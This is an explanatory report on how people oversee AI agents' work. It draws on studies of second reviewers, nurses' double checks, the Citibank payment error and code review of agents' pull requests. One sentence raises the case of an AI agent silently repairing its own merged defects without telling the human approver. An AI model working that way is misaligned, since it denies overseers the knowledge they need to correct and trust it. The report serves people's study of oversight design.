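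Asking what the agent has assumed may also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work feel harder. Doing both seemed no better than identifying assumptions alone and may have been worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they prefer is a poor way for a company to choose between them.

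For the bank-details request, the clerk might write: "This assumes that the email came from the supplier, that we have not already paid, and that I asked the agent to make payments." Each assumption suggests a check. A company can do this once for each common type of request and turn the answers into a procedure, so clerks do not have to think of the likely errors under pressure.

### When the overseer has no independent source or lacks the skill

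This advice assumes that independent evidence exists and that the overseer can understand it. Fok and Weld think most decisions cannot be easily verified, whatever explanation an AI provides. An overseer cannot look up whether a legal argument will persuade a judge, for example. Some tasks have no fixed answer. The participants who priced aquarium passes disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price, and some people in that study changed their goals partway through a task.

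Even when a task has a right answer, people's skill limits how well they can check the output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is what one would expect if people need to understand a task to test it. A beginner who is taught to "test the edge cases" still needs to know the task well enough to identify them.

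An employer can split the work of checking. Even a difficult output usually contains parts that someone can verify, such as the quotations, dates and sums in a legal brief. A junior employee can check those against their sources and leave the argument to a senior lawyer. This lets the senior lawyer spend time on the part that requires judgement, though it does not make the argument verifiable.

Splitting the judgement between a person and an AI has more mixed results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, to compare two arrangements. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. The second arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall.

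When the AI was wrong, however, separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate. People often made the same mistakes as the AI without having seen its answer, presumably because some cases are hard for both. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice after giving a different answer of their own kept their answer 80% of the time. Separate judgements were still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and the gains there outweighed the losses. But an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and separate judgements were worse for that purpose. Keeping the judgements apart prevents one from influencing the other, but they can still share an error if both draw on the same misleading picture.

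AI can also help the overseer check. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose with or without a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. The doctors were not treating real patients, but the gain suggests that an AI can help people who already have some skill do better on hard problems.

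However, the AI was also influenced by the doctor's answers, although its analysis was supposed to be independent in both arrangements. When it received those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when it had not received them. The sample was only 29 cases for each arrangement, but the gap is large. A second AI that is shown an agent's answer and asked whether it is correct may repeat the agent's mistake in the same way.

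A company that uses AI to check an agent's work should therefore give the checking AI the task and the original documents, withhold the agent's answer, and compare the two answers afterwards. For the supplier's invoice, the company would ask the second AI to extract the account number from the signed contract without telling it which number the agent proposes to pay. The clerk can then open the contract at the page the second AI cites and read the number there. If the contract gives no account number and nobody can reach the supplier, further reading can't confirm the number, and the clerk should hold the payment or record that the company is relying on the agent's word.

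## When does a second reviewer catch more than one?

In the bank-details example, the clerk asks a colleague for a second approval, a form of the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) notes that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under this rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. Banks apply the rule when they require two employees to open a vault or release a large payment.

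The rule makes theft harder for an insider, who now needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and it gives a second person a chance to catch honest mistakes. A dishonest clerk may give up on a theft because the colleague might look closely, even if the colleague rarely does. The chance of being checked doesn't deter honest mistakes in the same way, so someone has to notice them.

Evidence that requiring a second approver prevents theft is therefore not evidence that it catches mistakes, or vice versa. A bank that has had no thefts under the rule still doesn't know whether its second approvers would spot a wrong account number. If they often miss such mistakes, the rule may still be worth keeping to prevent theft.

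### How much a second person can add

In the example of 1,000 actions, one overseer misses 40% of the bad ones. Suppose a second overseer also misses 40%, independently of the first. Then 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the bad actions get past both, so together they catch 84%.

But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall. Both reviewers miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25%. They both miss this many even if they never speak to each other.

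The general formula is:

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each person misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two people always miss the same errors. With m at 40% and r at 0.5, both people miss 28% of the errors (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28).

People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. If loafing reduces the share of bad actions each person catches from 60% to 45%, and r is still 0.5, both miss about 43% of them. The pair then catches 57%, slightly less than the 60% one person catches working alone.

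| Illustrative reviewers | Each person catches | Correlation (r) | Bad actions stopped | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | – | 60% | 12.0 |
| Two people, unrelated misses | 60% | 0 | 84% | 16.8 |
| Two people, related misses | 60% | 0.5 | 72% | 14.4 |
| Two people trying less hard, unrelated misses | 45% | 0 | 70% | 14.0 |
| Two people trying less hard, related misses | 45% | 0.5 | 57% | 11.5 |

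In these figures, neither problem cancels the benefit of a second person, but the two together do.

A second reviewer also produces more false alarms if either person can stop an action. If two people each reject 5% of good actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would reject almost 10%, or about 96 of the 980 instead of 49. A pair with unrelated misses is still better than one person at telling bad actions from good ones, with a d' of about 2.3 compared with 1.9.

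### Sharing the job reduces effort

Several experiments have measured social loafing among people who monitor automated systems. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated control room at a chemical plant. An automated system reported on the state of the plant's reaction chambers 144 times. To verify a report fully, a participant had to open two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others believed the person at the next desk was checking the same reports and that only the team's result would count.

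People working alone fully checked an average of 112 reports, while people who thought they were sharing the job fully checked 85. Pairs reached 125 when a report counted as checked if either partner had checked it. This was not significantly more than one person alone, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

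A later pair of experiments, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even with both partners' results combined, pairs did no better than one person. Pairs in Skitka's flight simulator also made about as many errors as individuals.

Other pairs expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. Each member checked about as much as someone working alone and found about as many failures, and the pairs began to do better than individuals. Expecting individual feedback also reduced loafing in an earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*.

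Individual feedback in the control-room experiments restored the effort that people had stopped making when they shared the job, but it did not make them more careful than a person working alone. These results therefore need not conflict with the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, in which demands for accountability had no significant effect.

A company that plants errors in its clerks' work should therefore tell each clerk which of those errors they approved, instead of reporting only that the team approved a faulty payment.

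### Checking after a reliable partner

When two people check in sequence, the second can learn that the first rarely makes mistakes. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemical products after a partner had done so. Those whose partner was nearly perfect checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

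The main experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* replaced the human partner with a robot, so it is closer to overseeing an AI agent. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while the others received boards on which the robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was right until the last quarter of the images, where it missed five defects.

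People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot paid less attention to what they uncovered, which would resemble the empty checks in the spacecraft simulator.

The loafing reduced the benefit of having two checkers but did not remove it. The robot had marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last set of images, and the people who checked after it brought the total to about 22. People working alone would have found about 20, if they found all defects at the same rate as the five the robot missed.

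A blinded check, in which the second reviewer has not seen the first reviewer's answers, would prevent the second from relying on them. The second reviewer could still check less carefully, knowing that a good colleague has already looked.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second reviewers for decades. Before a nurse gives a patient certain drugs, a second nurse must check details such as the drug, the dose and the patient's identity. If the first nurse says "this is 5 mg of morphine" and asks the second nurse to confirm it, the check is primed, because the second nurse already knows what answer to expect.

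Researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, hospital policy required a second nurse to check independently, and the policy included a flow chart explaining how. The observers recorded what happened:

| Type of double check | Doses with a required check (of 3,563) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
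| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

Nurses almost always double-checked, but hardly ever in the way the policy described. Required checks made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check (odds ratio 0.89), but the true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

This evidence is about primed checks. Only 36 of the checks were independent, which is far too few to show whether independent checks work, and the researchers did not analyse them separately.

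Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that policy did not require them to. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for those that one nurse checked alone. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so priming cannot fully explain why the required checks seemed to achieve so little.

Perhaps nurses asked for a second check when they were unsure, which gave the colleague a real question to answer. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask. But nobody assigned these checks at random, and the nurses who chose them may have been more careful anyway. The drugs also differed, since policy exempted lower-risk ones such as creams and vitamins.

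Reviews of the wider research have not settled the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

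The review found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* still recommended using such checks selectively.

Training nurses to follow the policy may not be enough. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a lack of free colleagues, or a belief that the dose was low-risk. Education combined with visual reminders and tools for joint sign-off increased the number of checks, as did audits based on barcode scans. However, only four of the studies tested ways to improve adherence, and studies in this field often count a signature as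 a check. A programme can therefore produce more signatures without making the checks more independent.

### Trials with planted errors

Randomised trials can show what a second person adds when the check is done as intended. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, put pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses in a simulation with deliberate errors. Double-checking helped, with seven of the 21 pairs assigned to it identifying errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single-check, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed to identify them.

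The most direct test, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, appeared in March 2026. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals each gave drugs both with a single check and with an independent double check. The simulations contained 640 opportunities to detect an error.

| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check |
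|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Overall, double checks caught 11% more errors than single checks after adjustment for other factors, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 21%. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

Nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors, and pairs missed 22.3%. If each nurse in a pair had checked as well as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 11% (0.337²). A correlation of about 0.5 between their misses would explain the difference. So would a lower correlation combined with some loafing. The trial did find loafing, as nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they were the only checker than when they checked first and a colleague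 followed.

Only the experienced nurses clearly benefited from a double check. The small decline among the others could be due to chance. The experienced nurses also did somewhat worse than the others with a single check, which left them more room to improve, so the trial doesn't show that companies should reserve second approvals for senior staff. It suggests that a junior clerk may check a payment less carefully when someone else will look at it later.

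In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Here too, pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Interruptions made no measurable difference. The experiment compared only the two kinds of pairs, so it can't show how much either kind improved on one person checking alone.

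Working together can create an opportunity for error. Investigators of a 2024 incident on an Irish railway line found that two signallers had jointly set up the protection for a stretch of track because their workstation required two operators. *Recommendation 2026001-03*, from Ireland's Railway Accident Investigation Unit, identifies this design as a factor because it demanded close coordination.

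Conversation between reviewers is not always harmful. The CHARMED trial tested systematic cross-checking between doctors in emergency departments, where one doctor usually manages a patient alone (ACEP Now, *Cross-Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events*). Cross-checking significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses (2 Minute Medicine, *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*). A colleague may contribute more to a difficult diagnosis, where there is something to discuss, than to a comparison of two labels.

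The second person's instructions may matter as much as whether that person works separately. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* lists a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors when the checklist did not mention the patient's identifiers, and 80% when it included a step to verify them. This gain is far larger than the gain from adding a second person in any of the trials, but it applies to a single kind of error that the checklist named.

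### Three approvals for one payment

In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

Three people had approved the payment. The trial court found that one entered it in the bank's software, another checked it, and a more senior employee gave final approval. The software could pay the interest only as part of repaying the whole loan, so staff had to send the principal to an internal account. Doing so required changing three settings, but they changed only one, and all three believed that was enough.

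The bank's protection against a lone wrongdoer did not help because nobody was trying to steal. The reviewers all held the same wrong belief about the software, so their misses on this error were perfectly correlated. A fourth approver with that belief would have missed it too, however careful or independent. Even someone who did not understand the settings could have caught the mistake by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due.

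The trial court let some lenders keep about $500 million that Citibank had sent them by mistake. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court reversed the decision two years after the payment. The appeals court held that the lenders should have suspected a mistake, partly because Revlon's debt was not yet due. Citibank knew which investment firms to sue, but a company that pays a forged invoice may never find out who received the money.

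### Can more reviewers make errors more likely?

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding people can make a system less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security:

- Common-mode error: one fault can defeat the whole system, as when an extra guard turns out to be helping the attackers.
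- Social shirking: each guard relies on the others and does less.
- Overcompensation: people feel safer and take greater risks.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a calculation that assumed one guard alone is 75% effective and each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that the result depends on the 15-point reduction, for which there was no public data. If each added guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the result is very different. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

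| Effect of each added guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 0% |
| Minus 15% of current level (Bunn) | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Minus 5% of current level (Bunn) | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one in every row, so shirking alone is not an argument against a second reviewer. But these calculations assume that the guards fail independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, two guards under Sagan's assumption would succeed 72% of the time, slightly less often than one guard.

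Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires* to test Sagan's three reasons. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a problem is possible under certain assumptions, but not how often it occurs.

Common-mode error takes a different form when people approve payments. A guard who joins the attackers can do damage alone, but a dishonest approver still needs someone else's approval, so the greater danger for a company is a shared mistake, as at Citibank. Overcompensation is also plausible. A manager might let an AI agent prepare much larger payments because two people now approve them, which increases the company's risk if the two catch hardly more errors than one did.

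Shirking and deference occur in real safety checks. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed how staff at a British nuclear company carried out checks and found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed that someone else would spot any error, and people who checked a superior's work sometimes did not raise concerns.

Bunn suggested using measurement to address this uncertainty. Nuclear sites already hold mock attacks, which could show how well guard forces of different sizes perform. A company could run a similar test more cheaply by sending some planted errors to one clerk and some to two, then comparing how many get through.

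### How to set up a second approval

A company can help a pair of reviewers catch more errors by getting each one to try harder or by making them less likely to miss the same errors. Individual feedback affects how hard each one tries. In the illustrative figures, raising each reviewer's catch rate from 45% back to 60% would raise the pair's from 57% to 72%.

Blinding and separate sources affect the correlation. If they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2, the pair would catch 79%. The evidence for individual feedback is more direct, because experiments have shown that it restores the advantage of a pair. The evidence for separation comes mainly from the rail simulation, and the 2026 trial with nurses shows that even independent checkers can miss many of the same errors.

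To check a change of bank details, one clerk could get the account number from the supplier and the other from the signed contract, without seeing each other's answers. The payment system could then compare both with the agent's request. If one clerk is senior, hiding the senior's answer also prevents the junior from deferring to it.

The clerks could instead divide the work, with one ringing the supplier and the other looking for an earlier payment. This covers more kinds of error in the same time, but only one person checks for each kind. Dividing the work makes sense if each check is reliable and the company's main worry is a kind of error that nobody is looking for.

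Improving one person's check may also catch more errors than adding a second person. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* concludes that hospitals might do better to strengthen single checks than to require double checks everywhere. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, calling the supplier stopped 95% of the bad ones. Two clerks who each catch 60% by reading the request would stop 84% at best, and fewer if well-written forgeries tend to fool them both.

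If the company still wants a second approval, it should give the colleague a specific task, such as typing in the account number from the contract before seeing anyone else's answer. The colleague then has to look the number up. If the screen instead shows the first clerk's approval and a button marked "confirm", the colleague is likely to check with that approval already in mind.

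## What does code review show about checking work someone else produced?

Software companies have long asked a second person to approve work, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this. In code review, a programmer reads a change that someone else wrote before it becomes part of the shared code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the old and new lines. The reviewer comments on them and may ask for corrections. Someone then merges the change into the shared code or closes the request without merging it.

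Like the overseer of an AI agent, a code reviewer has to approve or reject work that someone else did, often with other work waiting. Researchers can measure how well a way of reviewing works by planting known defects in a change and counting how many people find them. The formal inspections of the 1970s followed a fixed process and ended in a meeting. Most companies now use a lighter form, which *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes as having brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals.

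### What reviewers miss on their own

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between developers probably came from how readily they reported problems rather than from skill.

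The order of files in a code review affects what reviewers find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown earlier received more comments. They then had developers review a change with two defects. The odds of finding one of the defects were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. If half of the reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a file's position is unrelated to how likely it is to contain an error.

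Reviewing in a fixed order can also help. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read a change's tests before the code they tested found more defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and the same proportion of defects in the code. The paper also reports that reviewers do worse on large, complex changes, and that those with better working memory find more of the defects spread over several places.

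*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study which found that reviewers left to themselves often judge unfamiliar code by familiar patterns or recent experience. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers whom others had recommended as excellent and found that they didn't follow a fixed routine either, but decided what to look at as they went along. This describes how good reviewers work, but it doesn't show that they would have found fewer defects with a set procedure.

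### Reading with a plan

The best-known comparison of cues and procedures in this field used documents rather than code. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) asked 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to find faults in specifications of what a program should do. Some teams read however they liked (ad hoc reading), and others used a checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a set of steps, such as listing the document's data items and comparing their definitions, for finding one class of fault.

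Teams that used scenarios found more faults than teams that used checklists or read ad hoc, and checklists were no better than ad hoc reading. Readers with a scenario were better at finding the faults it covered and no worse at finding the rest. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers, in a paper with the same title, and got the same ranking. Some later replications by other groups found no advantage for scenarios, so the result is encouraging but not settled.

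The scenarios also changed several things at once, giving each reader steps to carry out, dividing the work among the team, and narrowing each reader's attention to one class of fault. The division of work could explain why the teams did better, and the narrower focus could explain why readers found more of the faults they were looking for, so the steps themselves may have added little.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that checklists have had mixed results in other studies too. In one experiment, undergraduates who used a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. Another experiment with students found no significant difference.

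Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to a procedure in *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* Developers, most with little or no reviewing experience, reviewed code without help, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that took them through the change in a set order. The guided checklist worked better for a simple change and the ordinary checklist for a complex one, but the researchers found no strong overall link between guidance and performance. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that no strategy is best in every case, and that checklists help with complex reviews but may make simple ones worse.

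### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues tested the effect of attention separately from the effect of a list. They asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code contained two security flaws. The program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file after a database error. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

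One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security flaws and defined the term. Two of these groups also had a checklist to work through. The longer checklist had 22 questions, while the shorter one had seven, all relevant to this change. Both included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
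|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues found that when people were asked to look for security flaws, the share they found across both flaws rose from 12% to 54%. That is about four and a half times as high, a very large gain for an instruction that takes a few seconds to read. The paper reports that these people were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

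The instruction named a kind of error but gave no cue or procedure, and many participants evidently knew enough to recognise the error once they were looking for it. In the group without the instruction, people who missed the password in the log most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. One person who missed the use of MD5 had assumed there would be a separate security assessment, much as people who share a monitoring job rely on their partner.

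Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation for missing MD5, with or without the instruction, so attention alone was not enough for everyone. The only person who found the password in the log without the instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. This is a single case, but it shows how a specific, well-founded cue can work without a reminder.

The checklists made no significant difference beyond the instruction. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, since the true effect of the shorter list could plausibly be as much as 20 percentage points in either direction. But a company is unlikely to get better conditions for a checklist. The shorter list fitted the change, and the software warned people who left a question unanswered, yet more than half of the people who used the list missed the password in the log.

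Everyone reviewed the same flawed code, so these rates do not show whether the instruction also caused more false alarms. Naming the error probably did more than make reviewers suspicious, though, because suspicion alone is not enough to spot a password in a log.

### Questions and actions on a checklist

The results may be mixed partly because checklists differ in what they contain. An item can be a cue to look for, such as the letters "MD5" near a password, or a question to answer, such as whether the program reveals sensitive data. It can also be an action to take, such as causing a database error and reading what the program writes to the log.

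Braz and colleagues had reviewers answer questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". A reviewer could answer all of them without learning anything new about the code. A reviewer who causes the error produces evidence, because the password would appear in the log. In the study of 36 people who worked with a coding agent, nearly all of those who fixed a silent defect had first produced evidence of this kind.

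Porter and colleagues' scenarios were closer to prescribed actions, because readers had to make a list before judging anything. The checklist step that had nurses verify a patient's identifiers was also an action, and it worked well. But none of these experiments compared actions and questions on the same defects, so the advantage of actions remains an inference.

A clerk who thinks the bank details look right can tick "Are the bank details correct?" without checking them, but has to open the signed contract to type in the number from it.

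### Starting from an automated review

Many reviewers now read an AI system's comments on a change before they judge it themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on 29 developers, who reviewed some programs without help, some with a review written by ChatGPT, and some with a simulated review that identified every important issue.

Reviewers who started from an automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than people working alone but no more of the serious ones. The automated review did not save them time either.

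How much this matters depends on what the AI system overlooks. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's comments on 240 pull requests with 739 comments by human reviewers. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the reviewers did but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised. That model is several generations old, and current ones would do much better.

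A better automated reviewer would leave fewer errors for the person to find, but the remaining errors would be in the places the person is least likely to search. A developer can guard against this by reading the riskiest part of the change, such as the code that handles payments, before opening the automated comments.

### How people review agents' changes

Researchers have studied agents' pull requests mainly through AIDev, a large collection of pull requests from GitHub, mostly from 2025. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. This figure overstates the difference between agents and people because it includes many projects where reviews are rare. In projects with pull requests from both, agents' changes were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's.

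What differed was who did the reviewing. These shares are calculated from the published counts for the shared projects:

| Recorded review | Agents' changes (9,616) | People's changes (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By people and AI | 24% | 14% |
| By people only | 6% | 17% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the changes in each column. But on agents' changes, 26% of people's comments were commands to an AI system, such as an instruction to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Most of the other comments fell into a broad category that includes detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "looks good to me". The number of human comments is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone examined the code. It can also understate how closely they looked, since a developer can read a change carefully and merge it without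 commenting.

When an agent writes code, the developer who gave it the task does not always clearly count as an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that independent review has become more common if the agent is considered the author, but has fallen sharply if the agent is considered a tool and the developer is reviewing their own work. Calling the agent a tool seems more accurate when the developer planned the change with it, because both may have misunderstood the task in the same way. A clerk who has an agent process invoices and then approves its payments is in a similar position.

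Studies disagree on whether agents' changes take longer to review than people's. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' changes had a longer median time to merge and drew slightly more discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were merged faster overall, possibly because they were smaller and better defined, although changes by Copilot and Claude took longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

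Time to merge is a weak measure of how carefully a reviewer checked a change, because it includes the hours the change waits for a free reviewer or for automated tests to finish. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a change after a three-day wait appears slow.

Merge rates are also hard to interpret. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), developers merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of people's. The lower rate for agents could mean that reviewers were catching more bad changes, but developers also close requests for other reasons, such as when someone else has already solved the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of the rejected agent changes were clear failures by the agent.

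### Defects found after the merge

A better measure of what reviewers miss is how often someone has to repair a change after it has been merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes made within 30 days in the same project and in at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged which fixes in a sample were real repairs and which were unrelated edits, and a language model that agreed well with them judged the rest.

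Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. About half of the repairs came in the first week.

This does not necessarily mean that people review agents' code less well. If agents' changes contain more defects and reviewers catch the same proportion as before, more defects will get through. The figures also leave out any defect that nobody noticed within a month. Absolute rates will have changed since, because the agents in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

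Other studies give more mixed results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes one in which agents' code survived about as long as people's but was corrected at a 49% higher rate. In another, developers mostly changed AI-generated files to add features and human-written files to fix bugs. The results depend on whether researchers track lines, files or whole pull requests, and on whom they count as the author.

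Approval is not strong evidence of code quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents and found new problems in the code, including some severe bugs. Larger changes had more problems, and this difference in size accounted for most of the apparent differences between agents.

Reviewers had few outward signs of which changes would later need repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that four signals visible at the time of the merge were almost identical in those changes and the rest. The one useful signal was the number of commits, the separate steps in which an author saves work. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later repair. The comparison did not cover the content of the code, where a reviewer might have found better cues.

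The same agent that wrote a change also made 69.6% of the later repairs. That saves developers work, but if an agent repairs a defect without telling the developer who approved it, the developer may never find out and so can't learn from the mistake. A company could avoid this by sending each repair to the person who approved the original change.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, covers both the report and Amazon's denial.

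Internal documents described by CNBC suggest that Amazon did plan some extra scrutiny. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that a senior vice-president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. This friction could take many forms other than senior approval.

After an incident at its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025, Amazon said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by AI agents. Amazon has published no figures on whether the rule has prevented incidents, so none of this is evidence for or against requiring sign-off.

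In the one shopping-site incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A sign-off rule could miss this kind of error. A senior engineer who knew the system might have recognised the mistake, but one who checked the advice against the same wiki would have approved it, much like the three approvers at Citibank.

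### How far the parallel goes

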